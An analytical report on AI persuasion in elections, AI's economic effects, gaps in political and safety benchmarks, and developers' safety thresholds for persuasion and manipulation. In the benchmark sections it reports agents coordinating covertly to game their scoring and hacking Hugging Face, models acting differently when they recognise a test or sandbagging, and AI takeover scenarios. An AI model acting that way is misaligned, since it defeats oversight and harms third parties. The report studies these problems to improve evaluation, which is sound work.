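In at least one contrary case, the Zurich researchers' chatbot was very persuasive outside the laboratory, among Reddit readers who had not been recruited for a study. However, people come to r/ChangeMyView to read long arguments and to say when one has convinced them, so the chatbot already had their attention. This supports Tadepalli's own explanation that the difficulty is getting people to listen.

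### Voters who start the conversation themselves

Getting voters' attention is less of a problem if they go to the chatbot themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter named Taylor who asked Claude how to help keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the final round of the Los Angeles mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city councillor. No campaign paid for Taylor's attention. The newspaper suggests that the 2026 midterms may be the first US elections in which voters use AI in meaningful numbers.

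A small effect on many such people could outweigh a large effect on a few. In another invented example, 30% of voters ask a chatbot about an election, and its answers move them one point on average towards one candidate. This shifts the average across all voters by 0.3 points, about seven times the highest figure in the first row of the table above, although the chatbot is 13 times less persuasive.

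NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of what chatbots tell people about candidates. In the Georgia Senate race, the chatbots repeatedly cited the website of the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, because its policy pages were detailed and clearly labelled. Republicans had the advantage on the economy. A campaign can therefore reach more voters by writing better web pages, even through a chatbot that was not instructed to persuade anyone.

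A chatbot without such an instruction is probably less persuasive than those in the experiments, but its users may trust it more and return to it. Chen and colleagues studied only single conversations, and expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them.

### Two judgements

Felix Simon studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), he accepts the experimental results but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that shifting a view the person already holds is harder still. He expects these obstacles to limit persuasive AI for the foreseeable future, including for good causes such as helping people to stop smoking. This fits the midterm evidence well but fits the case of Taylor less well, since she had given the chatbot her attention and had not made up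 her mind.

Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, before the midterms, judges with moderate uncertainty that AI is between a median person and a median professional at persuasion. He gives more weight to his overall impression of effects in the world than to the experiments. His view is compatible with the finding that AI beats champion debaters, because he defines persuasion much more broadly. His definition includes capturing attention, building relationships, deceiving people and inventing new ideologies, while the experiments tested one typed conversation about one issue. An AI system could easily be better than any human in such a conversation and still be worse than a decent salesman at persuasion as Linch defines it.

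It is riskier to infer a lack of skill from a lack of visible effects, as Linch partly does. Few campaigns used conversational AI in 2026, and those that did often used it cautiously. AI persuasion could be rare because the systems are poor at it, or because potential users have not learned how to use them. These explanations call for different remedies. They also lead to different forecasts, because campaigns can learn a good deal in two years.

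### Exposure and use at work

Forecasts of what current capabilities will do to the economy differ even more widely. Wan and colleagues contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add roughly 0.9 to 1.6% to GDP in total over a decade, with Dario Amodei, who thinks it could enable growth of 10 to 20% a year. At 10% a year, the economy would be 2.6 times as large after ten years. Both men can see the same benchmark scores, so they must disagree mostly about what will happen between a score and a finished product.

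AI use is far below estimates of what is possible. Of the tasks that count as exposed in Wan and colleagues' simulation, 79.4% show low usage in Anthropic's data on Claude. Workers may not yet have taken up a useful tool, or the simulation may overstate how useful the chatbot is, and real workers tried it and gave up. The data are consistent with both explanations. They also cover only Claude, so people may be doing some of these tasks with ChatGPT or with software that has another company's model built in.

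Programming is a better test, because uptake there is high and much of the output is public. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported the results in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The figures of 180% and 30% can both be right if writing code is only part of the work of a release. Suppose it is 36% of the work, and AI makes programmers 2.8 times as fast at it and changes nothing else. A release that took 100 hours now takes 64 + 36/2.8, or about 77 hours, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. A benchmark that measured only coding would measure that gain accurately but overstate the gain in releases by a factor of six. The real share is unknown, and part of the gap may instead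 be because some of the extra code was worth less.

Downloads are a more direct measure of whether AI makes society richer than releases are, and releases are more direct than lines of code. If releases increase but downloads do not, the additional releases may be minor updates or programs that nobody needed. Users may also take time to find new products.

### Adoption and young workers

More firms use AI each year, but the increase is gradual. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reports that the share of US firms using AI, measured by the same Census question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large companies are adopting AI faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms reporting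 any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

The simplest explanation for flat earnings is that many companies are still paying for AI trials. AI could also be saving time without raising profits, because if every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition may pass the savings to customers. This is less plausible in the early years of a technology, when the first firms to adopt it should have an advantage over the rest.

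Employment figures give the testers some support. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Because exposure estimates are built from judgements about tasks, without employment data, this gap suggests they contain some information about where effects appear.

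The researchers did not, however, find widespread displacement. A forecaster who assumed that high exposure meant job losses would have been badly wrong about the workforce as a whole. The gap also does not prove that AI caused it. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, which may be why a young programmer is out of work. The evidence that AI caused the gap would be stronger if the gap were widest at firms that had adopted AI and absent at similar firms that had not.

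### Results that would change the argument

For persuasion, a campaign could run a much better test than any done in the midterms. It would text a million voters, of whom 17,000 would answer at Parsi's reply rate. It would then randomly assign those who answered to a chatbot that argues for the candidate or one that only explains how to vote. Because the comparison would include only people who replied, the low reply rate would no longer hide the effect. If 10 to 20% of them stayed engaged and moved by 13 points, the two groups would differ by 1.3 to 2.6 points on average. If all 8,500 people in each group answered a survey afterwards, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points.

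A difference of that size a few weeks later would strongly support the experimenters. A result near zero among people who had talked to the chatbot at length would most help the sceptics' case, because inattention could not explain it. Another low reply rate would add little evidence, since both sides already expect one. Running the trial with several models would also be useful. If the models that scored higher in the laboratory also persuaded more voters by text, laboratory scores would be useful for comparing systems even if every effect in the field was much smaller.

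For effects on work, the most informative results would come from firms that give AI to some teams at random and record what the teams deliver. The testers would be right if the time saved matched the estimates for the same tasks and the teams produced more work that customers paid for. The sceptics would have a strong case if use became high and output still did not increase. Low use alone is weak evidence for either side while the technology is new, because adoption takes time. That explanation becomes less convincing each year that people still do the exposed tasks without AI.

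## What standard tests leave out

A field trial can measure how a chatbot affected a campaign, but only after the chatbot is released. Before then, developers have to rely on tests, which leave out much of what makes politics difficult. Many test designers treat these gaps as engineering problems. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), however, argues that the idea of a "general" ability may be incoherent, and that researchers will still have to validate a model for their own task even with better benchmarks.

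### From a score to "good at politics"

Political skill, unlike height, is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores measure the construct it is named after.

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), describes three steps for checking a claim. The first is to decide whether the claim concerns something measurable or a construct such as reasoning, the second is to state it exactly, and the third is to ask whether the evidence supports it. In the brief's example, a high score on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, mostly supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker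 evidence about other sciences and largely fails to support claims about general reasoning.

The same steps apply to the claim "this model is good at politics". In PoliCon, which simulates European Parliament votes, about 90% of the two best models' draft resolutions passed by simple majority. The claims in the table get larger with each row.

| Claim | What it also assumes | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
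| The model's drafts pass 90% of simulated votes | Nothing, since this is the score | None |
| They would pass in a real parliament | Simulated members vote as real ones do | A language model estimated the votes |
| The model is good at finding compromises | Compromise is what wins the votes | With two parties, copying the larger one's position passed 80% |
| It is good at legislative politics | Drafting represents timing, deal-making and party discipline | The test includes none of these |
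| It is good at politics | The skill carries over to elections, ministries and other countries | The test covers one parliament |

Salaudeen and colleagues name these assumptions. The second row depends on criterion validity (agreement with a trusted standard), the third on construct validity, the fourth on content validity (coverage of all the relevant cases) and the fifth on external validity (the same result in other settings). They add consequential validity, which concerns how people use a score. For example, a political party that took a score of 90% as proof of political skill might let the model plan its strategy.

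Researchers can test whether a benchmark measures what it claims to measure (construct validity) by comparing it with other benchmarks. Scores on two tests of the same construct should correlate (convergent validity), and more strongly than scores on tests of different constructs (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checks this using 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, while capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like the other bias tests.

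A weak correlation doesn't prove that a test is bad, because two tests may define bias differently and both be reasonable. Still, political tests need the same check. If 20 models took tests of bargaining, coalition-building and persuasion, and the three rankings agreed with each other no more than they agreed with a mathematics ranking, there would be little reason to treat political skill as a separate ability. Khetan and Khetan note that many political benchmarks concentrate on whether a model leans left or right. These benchmarks don't try to measure skill.

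### Opponents, time and numbers

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 522 prominent benchmarks from industry indices, leading conferences and developers' reports. A language model read the paper or web page describing each one. Only 44 benchmarks involved anyone with conflicting interests or made the agent bear the consequences of its actions. Of these, 12 included an adversary or attacker and 3 included someone to negotiate with.

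Real opponents also learn. A bluff that wins ten negotiations may fail in the eleventh, once opponents have told each other about it. Vending-Bench 2, the newer vending-machine simulation, includes hostile suppliers, but a supplier can be hostile without learning anything about the agent. A better test would let a pool of human and AI opponents study the agent's earlier games, and report how its success changed between the first meeting and the tenth. Even that test would be incomplete, since a politician's future rivals may use AI systems that do not exist yet.

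Most tests are also short. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 68% rely on a single exchange with the model. A campaign lasts months, so trust has time to grow and mistakes have time to accumulate. An AI campaign manager with a 1% chance of making a ruinous mistake each day would score 99% on a one-day test but have only a 37% chance of getting through 100 days (0.99 to the power of 100). Simulations can compress months into hours, with delayed replies and unexpected news, but measuring how people's trust builds would require paying volunteers to return for weeks.

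Testing a single copy of a model in a single chat also poorly predicts what many copies can do. Barres and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board to game their scoring, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yu and colleagues cite LLMArena, a benchmark on which herding appeared only when several models interacted.

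Testers could give the same task to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of an AI system, with access to email, telephone and social media, and record how the results grow. In a simulated public consultation, for example, the thousandth letter might add almost nothing, because officials discount letters that look alike. But if the copies divided the work and wrote as different kinds of resident, they could achieve far more than testers would predict from a single copy's score. The officials would have to be simulated or played by informed volunteers, so the doubts about simulated politicians would also apply.

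### Money and office

An AI system's authority can matter more than its skill in determining how dangerous it is, but only 27 of the 522 benchmarks in Barres and colleagues' survey include any structure of authority. Eleven of these express it as a written policy the agent has to follow, such as a rule about when to transfer a customer to a human.

All 27 concern formal authority, the right to decide that comes with a position or contract. Real authority is effective control over a decision, and whoever has the relevant knowledge often holds it. A minister has formal authority over a budget, but if she signs whatever her AI system drafts because nobody else understands the figures, the system has much of the real authority. None of the prominent benchmarks covers this situation, although it is one of the main ways AI could gain influence in government without anyone granting it power.

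This is fairly simple to fix in a simulation. Testers could repeat a task with no budget, with £10,000 and with £1 million, and with the agent acting as a clerk, an adviser or a minister. They could also plant errors in the agent's advice, as in an audit of human reviewers. But a simulation would not show how real officials respond to a system that can spend public funds. Researchers could learn that only by observing actual use.

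### Work inside an organisation

Barres and colleagues distinguish a task's technical difficulty from the difficulty added by the organisation where it is done. In their example, two companies have merged and a human resources employee must work out the official service date for a group of staff. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, a consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some of it is contradictory or confidential. They describe such settings in four layers, and the table applies these layers to this case.

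| Layer | What it covers | In the merger example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of work | The conditions around the task | Five sources, conflicting records and a deadline |
| Coordination requirements | What those conditions oblige people to do | Ask each source, in a sensible order, and reconcile the answers |
| Governance mechanisms | The means the organisation provides | Confidentiality rules and a manager who can settle conflicts |
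| Performance outcomes | What counts as success | The right date, on time, with no confidences broken |

The first layer has six dimensions: how tasks depend on each other, who has the information, who has authority, when things must happen, whose interests conflict, and what changes while the work is under way. Only 118 of the 522 benchmarks (23%) are described as including any of the six, and only 81 measure performance on one of them separately. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none, because the agent works alone with the materials supplied at the start.

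This is a plausible reason why high scores on paid tasks have not produced equally large gains in output, although the survey does not test it. Government probably depends on such conditions even more than business does. If an official writes an excellent regulation but skips a required consultation, a court can strike the regulation down.

Barres and colleagues propose keeping the task the same and varying the setting. Their example is τ²-bench, a customer-service test whose lead author is also Barres. When the agent had to guide a customer through the steps instead of carrying them out itself, success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and by 25% for o4-mini. Both models are now old, but the comparison isolates the effect of depending on somebody else, which an overall score would not show.

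The survey relies on papers' descriptions of their benchmarks, so it probably misses task conditions that those descriptions omit. Two of its four authors work at Mercor, a company that sells expert labour for training and testing AI and could profit from demand for more elaborate tests. The gap also looks smaller outside the best-known benchmarks. Among 523 conference papers on tests with an organisational or game setting, 77% include at least one of the six dimensions. Developers could therefore fill part of the gap with existing tests.

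### Model judges

Even a realistic test needs a reliable grader. Yu and colleagues observe that the "true value" behind a safety score typically comes from an automated labeller or a model judge. Repeating the grading measures the judge's consistency but not its accuracy.

A judge that is usually right can still produce a badly wrong score when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds at 5% of its tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of good work and 10% of bad work. The measured success rate will be 14% (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), nearly three times the true rate. If human graders have measured the judge's two acceptance rates on a sample, the tester can correct the score by subtracting the acceptance rate for bad work and dividing by the difference between the two rates: (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

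The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same for new models, which they may not be. The Remote Labor Index's judge, for example, was far too lenient with newer agents. Testers therefore need to recheck a judge against human judgments for every new generation of models.

Political work is even harder to judge. Graders can determine whether a model refused a request, as in PowerBench, but not how many voters a speech would persuade. Models used as judges may also be politically biased, as those in PoliticsBench seemed to be.

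### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested. Such situational awareness is a particular problem for propensity scores, which are meant to measure what the model does when nobody is testing it.

Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests to help with power grabs when it recognises a test and 10% when it does not, and that it recognises half of the test prompts. The measured refusal rate will be 25%, but the model will refuse only 10% of such requests from users when they don't look like tests. Capability scores can be too low if a model fails on purpose to hide what it can do. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were trying to game their scoring, so systems can already act on what they learn about a test.

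Yu and colleagues recommend drawing test cases from real conversations between users and chatbots, mainly to make tests more realistic. This should also make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested. A developer could compare the model's answers to test prompts with its answers to similar requests from users, and treat a large difference as a warning. This would work for common requests, such as help with a campaign speech. It would work less well for the most serious ones, because few users ask for help with a coup, and a scenario with a fictional general and country looks very much like a test.

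### Training towards a published test

Developers can raise a score without improving the skill behind it. The training data may contain the test questions, or the developer may have trained the model on similar ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) describes the effect with a simple equation, s = q + ξ + ε/B, where s is the score, q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity. As B falls, the noise term ε/B grows.

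Each question adds its weight times φ(θ − c) × (1 − z) to B. The function φ is largest when the question's difficulty θ matches c, the capability of the best models, because questions that every model passes or every model fails do not distinguish between models. The exposure z runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for a fully predictable one.

Suppose an invented test has 100 equally weighted questions, with φ equal to 1 for the 20 hardest and 0.1 for the rest, so that B is 28 (20 × 1 + 80 × 0.1). If publication raises every question's exposure to 0.5, B falls to 14 and the noise doubles. The bias may grow too, since practice on the test raises s without raising q. If the questions stay secret but the models improve until only five remain difficult, B falls to 14.5 without any cheating.

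Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping questions secret while they are in use, but publishing who wrote them, how the institution checks for leaks and when it retires old questions. The Remote Labor Index already keeps most of its projects private. Secrecy is a bigger problem in politics, because voters and parties could not see whether the questions favour one side. Publishing questions once they are retired would be a reasonable compromise.

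Esposito and Zhang argue that only a small group of experts can write new questions hard enough to separate the best models, and that private producers will underinvest in benchmarks because everyone benefits from a good one. Their evidence comes from micro1, a platform that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. Among more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance, the pay premium over their main jobs was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. This shows that harder tasks pay more, but not that the resulting tests are valid. Politics was not one of the four fields, and higher pay may help less there because even campaign professionals are poor judges of what will persuade the public.

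Esposito and Zhang also warn that developers have an incentive to influence what a benchmark includes. The risk is real, although an Anthropic model initially ranked first on OpenAI's own benchmark, GDPval.

### Who decides what is legitimate

If a government asks a model how to pass an unpopular tax, the model might suggest attaching it to a disaster-relief bill that would be too politically damaging for the opposition to reject. One grader may consider this ordinary bargaining and another an abuse of procedure. Graders can avoid this dispute in a capability test by recording only whether the tax passed, but in a safety test they have to decide whether the model should have helped, and reasonable people will disagree.

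An early test shows how easily a grader's own view can become the standard. For *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, a post for the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, Turobov (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to assess the British compensation scheme for victims of infected blood. The model recommended sending the regulations back for immediate revision, mostly on procedural grounds. Turobov judged this outside the range of sensible political decisions. He may be right, but committees sometimes return draft rules, and another grader might have accepted the answer.

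Fairness raises the same problem. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, by Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, uses the term sometimes for equal performance across groups and sometimes for a minimum standard for every group. Suppose the minimum is 80%, and an agent handles benefit claims correctly for 95% of native speakers and 85% of other applicants. The agent meets the minimum standard but fails the test of equal performance.

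Yu and colleagues ask testers to state whose values define harm, and to treat systematic disagreement between groups as information instead of noise. If government supporters rate 90% of a model's advice as legitimate and opposition supporters 10%, the average of 50% hides their disagreement, which is the most important result. Testers who rely on the law are still choosing whose values to use. AIR 2024, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues examine in detail, takes its categories from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. This makes its values clear, but a model that obeyed an unjust law would score well on a test based on that law.

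### Proposals for better designs

Rystrøm and colleagues propose that tests for government should use realistic public-sector tasks, link them into whole processes, and report cost and fairness as well as success. They applied these criteria in turn to 518 benchmarks for AI agents. Of these, 308 used realistic tasks, and 94 of the 308 also linked tasks into processes. Eight of the 94 concerned the public sector, in fields such as court administration and logistics, and none of the eight reported both cost and fairness. A language model did the sorting and agreed poorly with human experts on which benchmarks linked their tasks, but it was more lenient than the experts on that criterion, so the final count of zero is probably sound.

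Turobov suggests a common core that tests respect for human rights and basic reasoning about norms and institutions, with optional modules for particular cultures, regions and institutions. A Belgian module could cover coalition talks, and an American one could cover how a bill gets through two chambers. This sensibly addresses the problem of external validity. The core would be harder to agree on, because people who accept the same human rights still disagree about taxes, policing and protest.

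Yu and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which would bring safety tests closer to engineering practice. Of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed, 79% rely mainly on pass or fail results, and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. They recommend justifying each level of severity and combining failure rates with estimates of how often the tested situation arises. They also recommend open-ended searches for unexpected failures, because 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks.

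Better test design could fill most of these gaps if the claim being tested is narrow enough. For example, a test can establish that a system negotiates municipal contracts well against opponents who know its methods, and a large developer could easily afford to run it. The broader claim that a system is "good at politics" probably can't be tested, because no sample of tasks covers all of politics and no neutral body can settle what good politics is.

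### What an adequate evaluation would record

- The exact claim, the country and institution it applies to, and the broader claims it does not support.
- Who the opponents were, what they knew about the system, and how results changed as they learned.
- How long the test lasted, in real or simulated time, with results at several points.
- How many copies ran, which channels they used, and whether they could communicate with each other.
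- The system's budget, permissions and formal office, and how many planted errors its human supervisors caught.
- The organisational conditions, with the score for the same task in a simpler setting.
- The versions of the model and the judge, their instructions and tools, and the judge's error rates against people or real outcomes.
- Any sign that the model recognised the test, and its behaviour on similar requests from real users.
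- Who wrote and funded the questions, how many are public, and when the institution last replaced them.
- Which standard of legitimacy the graders applied, and how far different groups of graders disagreed.

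## Whether such results can set safety thresholds

Even if an evaluation recorded everything on this list, a developer would still have to decide how to respond to the result. For biology and hacking, several developers have decided in advance by setting thresholds, which are levels of measured capability at which they require safeguards. They disagree about whether to require safeguards based on persuasion scores too, and none of them has set a threshold for political strategy.

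OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each category of risk it tracks. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Automated tests give the first indication that a model has reached a level, an internal group can ask for closer study, and the company's leaders make the final decision. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A persuasion score could not have triggered this process, because OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a category in April 2025.

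### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI graded persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy from low to critical. Version 2, which the company was still applying in September 2026, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document.

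A tracked category must meet five criteria. OpenAI concludes that persuasion does not meet them and refers to its definition of severe harm, but it does not assess each criterion separately. The last column of this table is therefore a reconstruction.

| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from AI to severe harm | A path exists, for example through a coup, but it is long |
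| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for harm | Experiments measure changed minds well and harm poorly |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A stolen election may cause neither |
| Net new | An outcome that tools from 2021 could not achieve at that scale or cost | Persuasion is old, though doing it this cheaply may be new |
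| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Opinions mostly drift back within a year, but an election result stands |

The exclusion of persuasion probably follows largely from the third criterion. Shevlane and colleagues' 2023 definition of extreme harm included disruption of the social and political order on a comparable scale, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts only casualties and economic damage. Under OpenAI's definition, a government could peacefully abolish elections without causing severe harm. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how persuasive the models are. OpenAI also made the decision before the large persuasion experiments of December 2025 and June 2026 were published.

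OpenAI's second reason is that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Its examples are C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for recording the origin of media content, and state laws on the same subject. These measures make sense for faked videos but do much less about persuasion in conversation. Participants in the 2025 election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed some of their minds.

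OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company will instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These rules of conduct replace a capability threshold, which would commit the company to act once a model is able to do something, whether or not it follows the rules. The difference matters in practice because a model may not follow its rules. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, and said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the document.

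Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a higher-level social and regulatory issue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion had not even become a "research category". The framework uses this class for capabilities that OpenAI cannot yet measure rigorously or that lack a developed account of how they would cause harm. Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger because OpenAI did put nuclear and radiological capabilities in that class, so it could have kept studying persuasion under the framework without committing to a threshold.

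### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still lists manipulation as one of three misuse risks, along with cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction.

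The company tests for manipulation with randomised experiments on people. Google DeepMind (2026) says that researchers record each participant's attitude and then assign the participant to a comparison group without AI, to "non-explicit steering" or to "explicit steering". Afterwards they measure the attitude again, give the participant a chance to act on it, and explain the experiment. The design covers both how well manipulation works (efficacy) and the model's tendency to manipulate (propensity). The "non-explicit steering" group presumably shows whether a model manipulates people without being explicitly told to.

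Google also sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, so that a model does not pass the critical level unnoticed between assessments. Suppose the critical level is a 20-point change in opinion and models gain about 4 points between assessments. An alert at 15 points would leave time for one more assessment before a model reached 20.

Choosing the 20 is the difficult part. The definition that Axios quotes does not specify how large a "substantial" change is or how long it must last. Most of the effect in the British experiments had faded within a year, so the same model could pass or fail depending on when the researchers measured it. Google calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory". The 2026 framework added an earlier tier for harm that is significant but not yet severe. That tier applies to weapons of mass destruction and misalignment but not to manipulation.

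Another provision could matter more than the number. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable, it considers which public models are similarly capable and what safeguards they have. If there are several with few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. That is reasonable for one company, but the leading models are already about equally persuasive, so every developer could say the same and none would have to do much to reduce the risk.

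An independent commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the earlier tier but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement and does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Anthropic's approach is harder to compare. Mowshowitz wrote in May 2025 that persuasion was missing from the similar frameworks of OpenAI's rivals, which would include Anthropic's. According to the same commentary, Anthropic has since committed to publishing Risk Reports on the overall risk from its models and to seeking outside review of those reports under certain conditions. It has also published a separate framework to meet its obligations under a California law and the European code of practice. The code covers manipulation, so Anthropic has to assess that risk to comply, whether or not its own policy includes a threshold for it.

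### Manipulation in the European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them and reduce the risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises the code's entry on harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers".

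Including decision-makers is sensible. Most voters ignore a campaign's texts, but someone trying to sway a finance minister needs the attention of only one person. The large persuasion experiments tested members of the public, so they provide little evidence about officials who have advisers and a professional interest in the answer.

As Emmerson and colleagues point out, the law lists risks but doesn't specify which tests provide meaningful evidence about them. Developers will find the usual ready-made benchmarks unsuitable. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare 194,955 questions from six benchmarks with the code's lists of capabilities and propensities. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (to present false or unsupported information as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance.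 The remaining 7.2% concerned everything else, including manipulation. No question concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities most relevant to losing control of an AI system.

The audit is less alarming than these figures make it look. Its six benchmarks are general tests of knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and social bias. They were not designed to detect self-replication, and specialised tests for that exist. The audit is good evidence that a company cannot meet the code by reporting its usual benchmark scores, but it does not show that better tests are unavailable.

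### Turning scores into ratings

Several groups have combined existing tests into ratings that a regulator or journalist could quickly understand. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) rated 18 models green, yellow or red for seven kinds of risk. Green means routine release, yellow means stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red means that development or release should stop. For persuasion and manipulation, most models were yellow and none was red.

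The report counts changes in "human or model opinions" as persuasion, so the test can use another language model instead of a voter. This makes the test cheap, but a model that changes its stated opinion after a few messages may simply tend to agree. All the models date from July 2025 or earlier, and 13 of the 18 were open models that anyone can download. A yellow rating comes too late for those 13, because nobody can control the release of a file already on thousands of computers.

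TakeOverBench, a website from two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, tracks progress towards four scenarios in which AI takes over. For the scenario in which AI systems in powerful positions collude, it lists political strategy as one of three capabilities. Its *Benchmarks* page gives a score of 23% for political strategy, but the figure comes from ForecastBench, which tests the ability to predict events rather than to gain power. The entry belongs to a version of GPT-5 "with crowd forecast", which suggests that the model could see what human forecasters had predicted. The score for persuasion comes from the "Make-me-say" word game, and in April 2026 it had gone 13 months without an update. The site warns that some scores may not perfectly reflect the capability. That warning is too weak for political strategy, because ForecastBench leaves out everything a politician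 does after making a forecast.

The most detailed attempt is the Systemic Risk Index, which Emmerson and colleagues published in September 2026. It grades nine developers from F− to A+ on the code's four risks, using 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks. Each question appears in several forms, such as reworded, in a more formal or casual style, or inside a long invented work scenario. The grades below count only a model's worst answer to each question. The manipulation score is the simple average of 11 tests. The last column shows this score recalculated from only two of them, SocialHarmBench and PersuSafety, which check whether a model agrees to produce harmful political content or to act as an unethical persuader.

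| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score | Manipulation | Manipulation, two tests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | 73.5 | 59.8 | 88 |
| OpenAI | B | 67.5 | 55.4 | 87 |
| xAI | C+ | 59.6 | 41.4 | 62 |
| Z.ai | C+ | 59.3 | 48.1 | 79 |
| Google | C | 50.9 | 37.4 | 54 |
| Alibaba | C | 48.3 | 39.1 | 64 |
| Meta | D+ | 33.9 | 31.3 | 45 |
| DeepSeek | D | 31.6 | 35.0 | 45 |
| Mistral | F+ | 17.9 | 26.7 | 17 |

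With the two tests, Anthropic and OpenAI would rise from C+ to A on manipulation, while Mistral would fall. The other nine tests cover, for example, whom a model names as role models for a given nationality, how it rates political leaders, and whether it detects that a famous quotation is credited to the wrong author. These may be worth knowing, but they are only loosely connected to distorting a population's beliefs, and none of the 11 tests measures whether anyone changed their mind.

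Counting the worst answer makes sense because a malicious user can rephrase a request until it works. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average about 72, but their worst-case scores are 36 and 50. For manipulation, however, the rewording sometimes changes which harm the question tests. A human rater compared 24 altered manipulation questions with the originals and found that only two-thirds still tested the same harm, compared with 83% across all four risks.

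A slider also lets users of the index take capability into account. If s is the safety score, c the model's score on a general capability index and w the weight given to capability, the adjusted score is s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w. With a safety score of 80 and a weight of 0.5, a model with a capability of 50 gets √(80 × 50), or about 63, and one with a capability of 10 gets √(80 × 90), or about 85. The principle is right, since a model that is willing to help with harmful tasks is less dangerous if it is bad at them. But general capability is a poor substitute for persuasiveness, which developers can raise in a small model with few resources.

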